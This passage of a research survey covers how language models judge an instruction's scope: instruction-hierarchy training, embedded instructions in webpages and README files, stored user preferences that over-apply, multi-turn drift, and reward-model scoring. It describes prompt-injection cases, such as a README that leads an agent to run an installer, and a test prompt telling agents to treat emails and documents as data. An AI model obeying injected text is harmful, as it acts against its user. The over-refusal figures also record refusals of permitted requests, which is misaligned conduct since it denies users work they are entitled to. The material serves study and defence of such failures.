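| The same, after training | 63.5% | 92.5% |

The larger model gained almost 20 points from the reminder alone, so it could evidently already apply the ranking but often failed to. A similar reminder did little to help the models of 2024. It lowered GPT-4o's average score on the first three tasks in the IHEval table from 71.7 to 65.7.

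OpenAI's training set, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe, uses an explicit rule for combining instructions. It adds a separate rank for developers, between the system message and the user. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, starting with the highest-ranked source:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets

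Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the developer wants only a translation and the user wants only a solution, no response satisfies both, so a model following the rule does not carry out the user's request.

The rule settles conflicts, but it doesn't determine which sentences are instructions to the system. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a café's webpage, and the page says "please include our opening hours when you write about us". Including the hours doesn't conflict with summarizing the page, so the rule wouldn't exclude the request. But the request isn't an instruction to the system, because the café was addressing journalists and the user never asked for the hours.

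Training on this set raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. To discourage needless refusals, the set includes harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential. The model's score on similar requests rose from 79% to 100%, but its score on another test of over-refusal fell from 91% to 90%. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

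Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, came closer to teaching the difference between an instruction and material. They wrote pairs of text-processing instructions that each apply to the message containing the other. In one pair, the system message says to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message says to swap capitals and lower case in the system message. In symbols, where s is the system message, u is the user's message, and T_s and T_u are the operations they ask for:

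preferred response = T_s(u)

rejected response = T_u(s)

The preferred response is the user's sentence, unchanged, inside the tags. The model has to treat a sentence that looks like a command as text to work on.

Chen and colleagues trained two small models on 9,544 such pairs. They divided each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. On tests unlike the training pairs, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. In one test, Qwen had to translate a French text containing a question about a biology experiment into Korean. It answered the question in Korean before training and translated it afterwards. In a few cases, the ratio went above 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues suggest adding examples without conflicts to the training.

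*ASIDE* (2025) instead builds the distinction between instructions and material into the model. It changes the numbers that represent each piece of text in the material, so the same word has a different internal form in an instruction and in a document. Models built this way separated instructions from material better, even without special safety training. However, the software has to know beforehand which text is material.

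Message labels don't always show who wrote the text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined what coding agents send to their models and found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labelled as the user's. A model that ranks instructions by label would give this text the user's authority.

### Following a checklist

A system that never follows instructions in attachments will fail when a user says "do what the attached checklist says". *AgentArmor* (2025) uses the term "transfer execution" for requests to follow instructions in a file. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deploy code according to its README file. The agent should read the file and carry out the steps.

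Chen and colleagues describe a case with the same kind of file but the opposite answer. The user asked only for an analysis of some code, and the README included an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run it, while the trained model summarised the code and asked first. The README files in the two cases could be identical, because the answer depends on what the user asked the agent to do with them.

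Similarly, a speaker who says "Dan was right that it would rain" adopts Dan's claim. A user who says "do what the checklist says" adopts the checklist's steps, which then have the user's authority and no more. If the developer has forbidden the agent to delete files, a step that deletes files is still forbidden. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to project notes that no longer match the code. The code has no authority of its own, but a user can add a sentence that gives it precedence over the notes, and the agent then follows the code as part of following the user.

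This kind of delegation covers only the source the user names. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test for office agents, includes a prompt that tells the agent to follow one particular instruction file, treat the contents of emails, documents and comments as data, and skip embedded requests that go beyond the task. The last rule is easy to apply to a stray comment in a document but harder to apply to a checklist, because the checklist partly defines the task. A user who hasn't read the checklist can't have had each step in mind, but the purpose of the task still sets some limits. For example, emailing figures to an accountant is normal when closing the monthly accounts but strange when proofreading a brochure.

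Sometimes the delegation is a standing convention. *Harness-IF* counts project files such as CONTRIBUTING.md among coding agents' sources of instructions, and users expect agents to follow these files without being reminded.

A document can also contain useful commands that are not instructions to the system. In a recipe, "preheat the oven" is meant for the reader, but a user who wants a shopping list needs only the ingredients. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked an agent to copy the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies from a recipe collection. A filter meant to remove embedded instructions also removed harmless content from the document.

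Many tests wouldn't penalise a system for ignoring every embedded instruction. In *AgentDyn*, Li and Wen (2026) found that existing security benchmarks for agents lacked helpful third-party instructions. They wrote 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and included such instructions so that an agent can't succeed by ignoring all embedded instructions.

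## Preferences given once and kept for later

A user who tells an assistant "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" probably wants that to hold next month too. A developer can make the preference last by training the feedback into the model's weights, so that the model follows it without a reminder. Or the software can save the sentence as text and add it to the prompt in later conversations, as the memory features of many assistants do.

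After a model is trained on a preference, it no longer has the words "to my boss" in its context, so it must have learned from examples where the preference applies. If the preference is stored as text, those words may still be there, but the model has to decide in every conversation whether they apply. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of learning from written feedback. Some training methods keep the full wording, while others reduce it to a choice between two responses or a single number, which loses any stated scope.

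### Training feedback into the weights

*RLVF* introduces a method called C3PO, which teaches a model a piece of feedback together with its limits. In one example, the user wants specific Python coding questions answered with only a code snippet and no explanation. C3PO handles this in three steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of prompt for which the feedback might matter and writes prompts of each kind. Some are in scope, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. Others are near-scope, meaning that they look similar but fall outside the feedback, such as a question about good C++ libraries. A third set, from an existing collection, is unrelated, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.
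2. The original model answers all the prompts. For the in-scope prompts, it then revises its answers to follow the feedback.
3. The model trains on all three sets, with one loss for the in-scope prompts and another for the rest.

The combined loss is:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a revised answer w and an original answer l:

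L_DPO = −log sigmoid(log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)])

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the log of each ratio in place of a reward model's score. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at about 0.69. It falls as the revised answer becomes more likely relative to the original answer.

The other two terms preserve the original model's behaviour. Each is −log π(y|x), where y is the original model's answer, so the loss rises if that answer becomes less likely. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly training preserves the old behaviour.

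No person labels these prompts, so GPT-4 alone determines the scope. If GPT-4 treats a text message to the boss as near-scope, the model learns to leave emojis in those messages, even if the user would disagree.

### How well C3PO respects scope

The experiments used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In the table, the in-scope score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the original ones. The out-of-scope score is the average size of any change on near-scope and unrelated prompts, so lower is better. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the out-of-scope score.

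| Method | In scope | Out of scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Same, plus original answers outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also greatly changed answers where the feedback didn't apply, even though the prompt included an instruction to use it only when relevant. C3PO kept most of the benefit and cut the unwanted change by 70%.

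DPO alone did worst even on the in-scope prompts, so the terms that protect old behaviour seem to do more than limit where the feedback applies. Without them, the training may have damaged the model's answers in general. But the model followed the feedback much less well inside the scope when the protection was too strong, with the researchers holding its full set of word probabilities fixed outside the scope instead of only keeping its old answers likely.

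The out-of-scope score measures change only in the behaviour that the feedback is about. If training on code snippets made a model's history answers less accurate but no shorter, the score would not show it.

C3PO stores what it learns from each piece of feedback in a small set of add-on weights. In tests on ten pairs of feedback, adding the two sets together worked about as well as using each one separately. This is encouraging, but a long-term user might give dozens of instructions with overlapping scopes.

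Later methods also learn from the wording of feedback. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on responses paired with comments about them, so that a developer can later ask for the kind of response that earns a given comment. In one experiment, concise responses received approving comments, and training on those comments made the responses shorter and shorter until their length collapsed. Removing the comments about length stopped the collapse. Praise for brevity on one problem had apparently become a general preference for brevity.

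In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge comments on a response, the model tries again using the comment, and training teaches it to make the same improvement without the comment. If the comment applies only to some cases, the model has to learn that limit from the training examples. C3PO uses near-scope prompts to teach such limits.

### Stored preferences that turn up in the wrong place

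Researchers say a model over-personalizes when it applies stored preferences too broadly. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for this with ten invented users. Each had about 152 entries in memory, five of which were preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Models wrote messages for these users in 39 formal situations. In a message to a tax official, for example, bold text is fine but jokes are not. Three of the researchers labelled which preferences suited each situation, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

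The table shows how often four models applied preferences they should have left out, and how often they applied preferences they should have used. The last two columns show the same rates when the prompt also included an instruction to include suitable preferences and suppress the others.

| Model | Wrongly applied | Rightly applied | Wrongly applied, with the extra instruction | Rightly applied, with the extra instruction |
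|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

A model that applied preferences regardless of the situation would have equal rates in the first two columns, and Gemini came close. All ten models in the study could list every preference when asked, so forgetting didn't cause the errors. Nicknames and emojis were especially hard to suppress. For example, one message to a property insurance agent introduced the user as "Rambo". Turning on reasoning made two models apply more preferences of both kinds.

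Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules to enforce everywhere. The last two columns suggest that models often do this by default, rather than because they can't tell when a preference applies. One extra instruction removed most of Gemini's errors while lowering its score on the preferences it should have used by less than four points. The stored entries are also easy to read as applying everywhere, because an entry such as a liking for sarcasm doesn't specify when it applies. It could cover how the assistant talks to the user, or everything it writes on the user's behalf.

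*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, which covers everyday requests. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to, and a system that applies the preference will recommend the wrong tracks. In one test, models had to say whether a single preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. People correctly ignored 86% of the irrelevant preferences, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest of the four models did worst on this test, so the evidence for that is weak.

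Their remedy has the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. For a request q, a memory m and a possible intention i:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep music suggests they don't want it. This method handled every preference correctly in 73% of problem cases from a commercial assistant, up from 48% with an ordinary prompt. A simple reminder to judge whether each memory was relevant lowered the figure to 13%, so reminders don't reliably help, despite the *BenchPreS* results.

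In other benchmarks, the problem is common but not uniform. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that adding a memory system lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that memory modules increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others. The benchmark treats it as an error to use a preference where it is irrelevant or inappropriate, to use it to flatter the user, or to repeat it until it becomes tiresome.

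All of these benchmarks need someone to decide which preferences apply in which situations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has users decide by comparing responses that use their memories in different ways.

### Whether models know that a preference doesn't apply

A model might include a joke in a letter to a tax official because it judges jokes suitable there, or because it judges them unsuitable but includes one anyway. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) tried to separate these two causes. They asked models to label each stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress", and separately asked them to write the response. GPT-5.4 then scored from 1 to 10 how much the response reflected preferences that it should have left out. The table gives their results on BenchPreS.

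| Model | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly | Leakage when only writing | Leakage when labelling, then writing | Leakage with labels from a separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Gemma identified almost every unsuitable preference when asked directly, yet often used them in its responses. On RPEval's explicit preferences, the four models that Jang and colleagues tested correctly labelled 74% to 81% of the irrelevant ones, far more than the models that Feng and colleagues tested. Jang and colleagues used newer models and different prompts, translated the data from Chinese, and offered two labels instead of three. A model may label a preference that is faintly connected to a request "support" when that option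 exists, and "Suppress" when the only alternative is "Apply".

To test whether this information was still present while the models prepared to write, Jang and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal activations at the end of each preference. A probe trained on the labelling task also worked on the writing task. Given one suitable and one unsuitable preference, it ranked them correctly at least 80% of the time in the middle and later layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and no preference appeared in both the training and the test data. The activations therefore contained the information, but a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, and the probe's confidence did not reliably predict whether the model would behave correctly.

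A model that labels the preferences before writing can choose the wrong label and follow it, or choose the right label and then write something that contradicts it. Wrong labels were the more common error in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Labels were also often less accurate than when the model only had to label. For example, Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on unsuitable BenchPreS preferences fell from 84% when it only labeled to 19% when it also had to write.

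Jang and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the decision. That describes Ministral-3-8B well, but it is less convincing for Gemma, whose leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83 when it had to write down its labels. Wrong labels therefore probably didn't cause most of the leakage in its ordinary responses. Gemma may not have decided on the labels before it started writing. Turning on its thinking mode alone didn't fix this, since its leakage was 9.57 in that mode. In this report's terms, this looks more like failed execution than a misreading.

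*Know It, Act on It* (2026) reached a different conclusion about preferences that models recall but don't turn into suitable behaviour. It attributed most of the errors to poor comprehension and the rest to retrieval and application. Both findings could be right if models fail to use preferences for different reasons than they overuse them.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

A doctor who starts flagging more healthy scans as suspicious may have become worse at telling healthy scans from diseased ones, or may have become quicker to flag any scan. Signal detection theory calls the first a loss of sensitivity and the second a response bias. Jang and colleagues applied the same distinction to the labels, in an analysis they call ABIDE. They took the model's probabilities at the moment it chose each label and calculated a decision score:

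s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score means the model favours "Apply". If the model loses sensitivity, the scores of suitable and unsuitable preferences overlap more. If it becomes biased towards "Apply", both sets of scores rise together, and more unsuitable preferences score above zero.

Jang and colleagues compared prompts that were identical except for a second step. One had no second step, one asked for the fixed phrase "Task completed." and one asked for a personalised response. They recorded the scores before the second step and never had the model carry it out. They also filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences, so that one mistake couldn't cause the next. Two measures summarise the results:

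Bias shift = ½ [(change in mean s for suitable preferences) + (change in mean s for unsuitable preferences)]

AUC = the probability that a random suitable preference has a higher s than a random unsuitable one, with ties counting as half

The prospect of writing a response raised the scores in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.30 and 5.17. The fixed phrase changed them by between −1.07 and 0.19. For Ministral-3-14B on BenchPreS, the prospect of writing a response raised the scores by 2.44, which is enough to increase the chance of the label "Apply" from 18% to 72% for an unsuitable preference with a score of −1.5.

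AUC changed by less than the noise margin in 11 of the 12 combinations. Jang and colleagues conclude that this rules out a loss of sensitivity, but that claim is slightly too strong. Nine of the 12 changes were negative, and the margin for Ministral-3-8B was as wide as 0.12, so a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The bias is still a much clearer effect.

The wording of the second step explains part of the shift. In Ministral-3-14B, the full writing instruction produced an average shift of 1.51, and a shorter version without the words "Apply" and "Suppress" produced 0.89. Asking for arithmetic instead produced a shift of 0.47. Any demanding second task may therefore push a model somewhat towards "Apply", and writing a response may push it further.

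### Correcting the bias

If the error is a uniform shift, subtracting a single number should undo it. Jang and colleagues measured the shift λ on a fifth of the data, separately for each model and dataset, then used s − λ in place of s when the model chose its labels. On BenchPreS, this raised the share of unsuitable preferences labelled correctly from 15% to 71% for Ministral-3-8B, from 62% to 85% for Ministral-3-14B, from 80% to 92% for Qwen and from 86% to 95% for Gemma.

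The effect on the responses was smaller, at least on RPEval's explicit preferences. Leakage fell from 5.37 to 4.94 for Ministral-3-8B and by a similar amount for Ministral-3-14B and Qwen, while Gemma's results didn't change. The three models that improved became slightly less accurate on suitable preferences, but their responses reflected those preferences at least as well as before.

These results support the diagnosis but don't offer a ready-made fix. The shift varied widely even within one model, from 1.0 to 2.4 for Ministral-3-14B, so a developer would need labelled examples from their own application. The developer would also need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

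Asking for the labels in a separate request avoids both problems. This reduced leakage to between 1.06 and 3.32, as the last column of the BenchPreS table shows. The approach works less well when the model has to infer preferences from old conversations. On that part of RPEval, leakage was still 4.9 to 6.2, compared with 6.2 to 7.3 for ordinary responses.

Grouping stored entries by area of life, instead of giving the model one long list, can also help a little. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, and their best format reduced leakage from one area into another by an average of 8.8%.

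### Memories that lose their conditions

None of these methods can help if the stored text no longer states the scope. Many memory systems use a language model to summarise a conversation and save only the summary. If "no emojis in emails to my boss" becomes "dislikes emojis", the misreading happened when the system wrote the summary, and a model that later removes emojis from a birthday message is following its instructions correctly.

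*MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) tests four memory systems for this error. In one example, a short essay mentions that a character called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The model must then say whether Sylas, who has been meditating, would draw one now. A system that saved only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" would lead the model to the wrong answer. A harder version spreads the behaviour, the condition and the link between them over three sentences.

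All four systems lost or altered important details in the harder version. One failure involved a character who, according to the essay, builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved memories connected his work with bursts of focus but omitted the number. When asked whether he would start building at 5 out of 10, the model answered "Probably not" but suggested he might do some related work.

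Using a stronger model inside the memory system generally didn't improve results. Storing conversations word for word prevents this kind of loss by design, and it did best on the conditional facts. But it did worse when the model had to combine facts from several conversations, and it added much more text to the prompt. A developer could instead save each preference as a short entry with a separate field for its condition, though Garg and colleagues didn't test that.

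A system that never applies the fact can get a misleadingly high score on the easier version of the test, because the correct answer was "no" for 68 of its 100 questions. The harder version had almost equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

A preference can also have a time limit that nobody stated. Jiang and colleagues distinguish long-term preferences from short-term ones, such as those connected with a trip or a medical appointment, which may end when the occasion does. They built their simulated users from records of social media activity. A preference based on explicit actions, such as likes, needed 20 supporting events to count as long-term but only three to count as short-term. A system that saves a preference after one remark has much less evidence that the preference will last.

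### From one turn to the next

If a user asks for results in a table, the request probably also covers later replies in the same conversation. If the user then writes "skip the table this once", the system should omit the table from one reply and use it again in the next. If they write "stop using tables", the system should not go back to using them.

*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) describes these differences as changes of state. Each instruction has a scope: the whole session, the current turn, a set number of turns, or any time a condition holds. A later message can replace an instruction, cancel it or suspend it for a while. A system can make two errors, omission, which is breaking an instruction that is still in force, and residue, which is following one that has lapsed. In this report's terms, these are under-application and over-application across time.

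Most of the evidence is about models failing to apply an earlier preference. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models kept following constraints taken from real conversations, such as answering without pronouns, over 50 turns. With one constraint from the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the user added the three one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the drops were about 11%, 25% and 40%.

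These look mostly like failures to carry out an instruction rather than misreadings of its scope. Accuracy declined gradually, whereas a model that took the constraint to cover only the first reply would have dropped it at the second turn. When a user replaced the constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to its initial level, so the models had not lost the ability to follow constraints late in a conversation. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) also found that models could repeat earlier instructions accurately but fail to follow them. In its examples, the models' attention was mostly on the latest instruction. Kruthof's models similarly restated constraints and then broke them in their proposals.

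*DIAL* (2026), which trains models to follow an instruction to a chosen degree, compared giving an instruction once with restating it in every turn. The effect of an instruction given once faded in later turns, even with the study's own method. Repeating the instruction is an obvious remedy, and stored preferences may fade less because the software gives them to the model again in each new conversation.

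Training can also reduce omission. Yang generated 30-turn conversations in which instructions kept changing, then trained models to write out the current state of every instruction before answering. On *SEQUOR* conversations with three constraints, this training reduced Qwen3-32B's loss of accuracy over 30 turns from 32.5 points to 3.0. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark where users don't withdraw instructions, the trained model scored 50.9%, while a rival method for handling complex instructions scored 57.8%. The benefit may therefore depend on how often instructions change.

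These results are little evidence about residue, because *SEQUOR* checks only the constraints in force. Residue is also harder to measure. If a user withdraws a ban on the first person, the model may still leave out "I" because it is obeying the ban or because it has no reason to use the word. In Yang's data, 37.8% of the lapsed instructions were pure bans of this kind, and Yang excluded them when counting residue. A similar problem arises when a user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, since a 400-word reply satisfies both.

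The evidence is clearer that a preference can stay active in matters it never covered. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gave models a persona in the system prompt and tested whether it influenced unrelated choices. It still did at the tenth turn in all eight models. The researchers then added a sentence giving the person ordinary, understated preferences about everything else. This reduced the unwanted influence in every model, but kept it below the study's threshold throughout in only three. Those three models' choices moved too far towards the understated preferences.

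## How reward models and judges assess scope

A reward model or judge, like the policy, has to interpret an instruction's scope, and its mistakes carry over into training and benchmark results.

### One score for a whole response

Most reward models read the prompt and the response as one continuous text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the model computes the score from its internal representation at the last position of that text. Anything the model detects in a section can affect the score only through that position, and the score doesn't show which section raised or lowered it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, contrasts models that score the output as a whole with process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Reasoning steps are different from document sections, though, and a process reward model would still need to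 know which instructions apply to each step.

Suppose three reports are written under the rule "In the summary, if you mention a competitor, do not name it." Report A never names a competitor, which over-applies the rule. Report B names competitors four times, always outside the summary, which is what the user wanted. Report C has the same four names and one more in the summary, which breaks the rule.

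A toy reward model could score the reports by counting names in two places:

r = −αs − βt

Here s is the number of names in the summary, t is the number elsewhere, and α and β are weights that start at zero. The rule gives training a reason to raise α but no reason to raise β. Now suppose a person prefers A to C, which is a sensible choice. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the gap between the two scores, which is α + 4β. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the gap, so β grows four times as fast as α. By the time α reaches 0.1, β is 0.4:

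| Report | Names in the summary | Names elsewhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, over-applies the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, correct | 0 | 4 | −1.6 |
| C, breaks the rule | 1 | 4 | −1.7 |

The correct report scores barely better than the one that breaks the rule. Choosing B over C would have trained only α, and choosing B over A would have lowered β. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data because two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways.

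### Whether reward models use the prompt

A scope phrase such as "in the summary" is part of the prompt, so a reward model that ignores the prompt can't take it into account. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that Bradley-Terry training allows this because each pair of responses typically appears in the data with only one prompt. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning which response is better without learning how that depends on the prompt.

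One experiment measured the gap between the scores that the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B gave to chosen and rejected responses, using two datasets from its training. It compared the gaps under the original prompts with those under random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

Mao and colleagues divide the score into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't:

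r(x,y) = r₁(x,y) + r₂(y)

For two responses, let Δr(x) be the gap between their scores under prompt x. The prompt-free part of the gap is the number d for which the remainder favours neither response on average:

average over x of sigmoid(Δr(x) − d) = ½

Suppose a reward model scores report A three points above report B when the rule covers the whole report, and one point below B when it covers only the summary. If the two prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap d is the average, one point in A's favour, and the prompt moves the gap two points in either direction. Without the prompt-related part, the model would score A higher under both rules. To reduce such prompt-free preferences, Mao and colleagues train first on pairs where d is small, which they report improves how well the reward model generalises.

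Their swap test is weaker evidence about scope than it may seem. If the new prompt asks for a holiday itinerary, neither report answers it, so it isn't clearly a mistake for a reward model to still prefer the better-written one.

There is also good evidence that reward models use the prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models score each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. The response's own prompt produced the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, depending on the model, compared with 20% by chance. In another test, they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. The correlation between the models' average score for each prompt's responses and people's average rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

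The two findings are compatible. A wrong prompt can lower the scores of both responses by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Judging scope depends on that gap, because the reward model has to decide whether A or B is better under a given rule. Random prompts are also much easier to tell apart than two versions of one rule. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used prompts for related tasks instead of random ones, the average drop in score was 29% to 48% smaller in five of the six models. Neither study changed only the scope of an instruction.

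*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) made a similarly small edit, changing only a demographic attribute in the prompt and keeping the response identical. Responses written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" version. Responses written for the "black" version also scored 0.153 higher under the "white" one. Averaging the two gaps gives a shift of about 0.24 that applies to both sets of responses, which leaves only about 0.09 as a bonus for matching the original prompt. The small edit changed the reward model's scores, but most of that change would cancel out in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

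Surface features also affect reward models' scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It measures these features across the whole response, regardless of where they appear. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that scores also correlate with how closely a response matches the style of particular language models. The effect is modest, accounting on average for about 1% of the variation in response rankings, and for 4% to 16% for the language models with the strongest correlations.

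*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every token (a word or word fragment) in each reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for Gemma-based models and 128,000 for Llama 3 ones. The resulting complete ranking of answers doesn't show how the models judge scope, because a one-word answer has no sections. It would be more informative to score two versions of a report, one with a name in the third section and one with that name moved to the summary.

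One remedy, proposed in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), is to train a decoder to recover the prompt from the response and use it to tie the reward to what the prompt asked for. Given report A, such a decoder might recover a ban on competitors' names throughout, which would show that the instruction had been applied too broadly. But the study tested the decoder on a much easier task, distinguishing good responses from rejected or restyled ones.

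### Scoring each constraint separately

A developer can instead score each constraint separately and average the scores. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a Bradley-Terry reward model on 50 groups of responses. Each group contained five responses to an instruction with five constraints. One response met one constraint, another met two, and so on up to all five. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the human ranking. Kendall's tau is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random rankings.

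| Method | Kendall's tau | Time per group |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 0.488 | 0.4 seconds |
| Constraint-level reward model | 0.612 | 0.3 seconds |
| QwQ-32B as a judge of each constraint | 0.732 | 35.7 seconds |

If there were no ties, these figures mean the methods ordered about 74%, 81% and 87% of the pairs correctly. The constraint-level model was clearly better than the Bradley-Terry model and far faster than the judge, but the test favoured it because the correct ranking depended only on the number of constraints met.

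The model's training data also contained little information about scope. Ren and colleagues added constraints to an instruction one at a time, using a response written with each new constraint as a positive example and one written without it as a negative example. For the competitor rule, the negative example might use names throughout and the positive one none. The model could learn to tell them apart without learning where the rule applies.

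### IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first two authors with *ScopeIF*, is a much larger test. It has 842 instructions, some of which depend on earlier turns or a system message. For each instruction, a single language model wrote eight responses, which kept differences in style small. People then judged every response against a checklist of the instruction's constraints.

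With j_k(y) = 1 if response y meets constraint k and 0 if it doesn't, the benchmark counts y as better than z only if:

j_k(y) ≥ j_k(z) for every k, and j_k(y) > j_k(z) for at least one k

If one response meets only the word limit and the other meets only the language requirement, neither counts as better, so the benchmark leaves the pair out. Human reviewers also removed ambiguous ones from the rest, leaving 9,145 pairs.

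Judges ranked the responses with and without a checklist. When given the checklist, a judge marked each item, and a response's score was the share of items it met. Without it, general language models compared the responses two at a time, while most of the dedicated reward models scored each response on its own. The table gives Kendall's tau with the checklist, then without it.

| Judge | Single message | Several turns | System message |
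|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.244 / 0.189 | 0.259 / 0.163 | 0.352 / 0.035 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | none / 0.153 | none / 0.205 | none / 0.039 |

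Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge overall, averaging 0.609 with the checklist, compared with 0.755 for people. Every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best of them, averaged 0.133, which means it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly.

Wen and colleagues conclude that judges do better when they assess constraints individually, probably because it is hard to find all the constraints in a complex instruction. For the first three judges, the table supports this only when requirements came from earlier turns or a system message. When the instruction was a single message, the checklist made almost no difference or slightly hurt. Annotators had already settled much of the scope by removing expired requirements from the checklists, so a judge with a checklist didn't have to work out which requirements were still in force.

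Much of the judges' difficulty with system messages comes from conflicts with the user's message. In one example, the system message asks for exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark gives the system message priority, but judges without a checklist often preferred the response that obeyed the user. On the 50 instructions taken from IHEval, where such conflicts are common, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, far worse than chance. If every instruction counts equally, leaving out those 50 would raise its score on system messages from 0.208 to about 0.38, close to its score on single messages. Judges can thus share the policies' tendency to put the user's latest request first, and a judge with that tendency would reward it.

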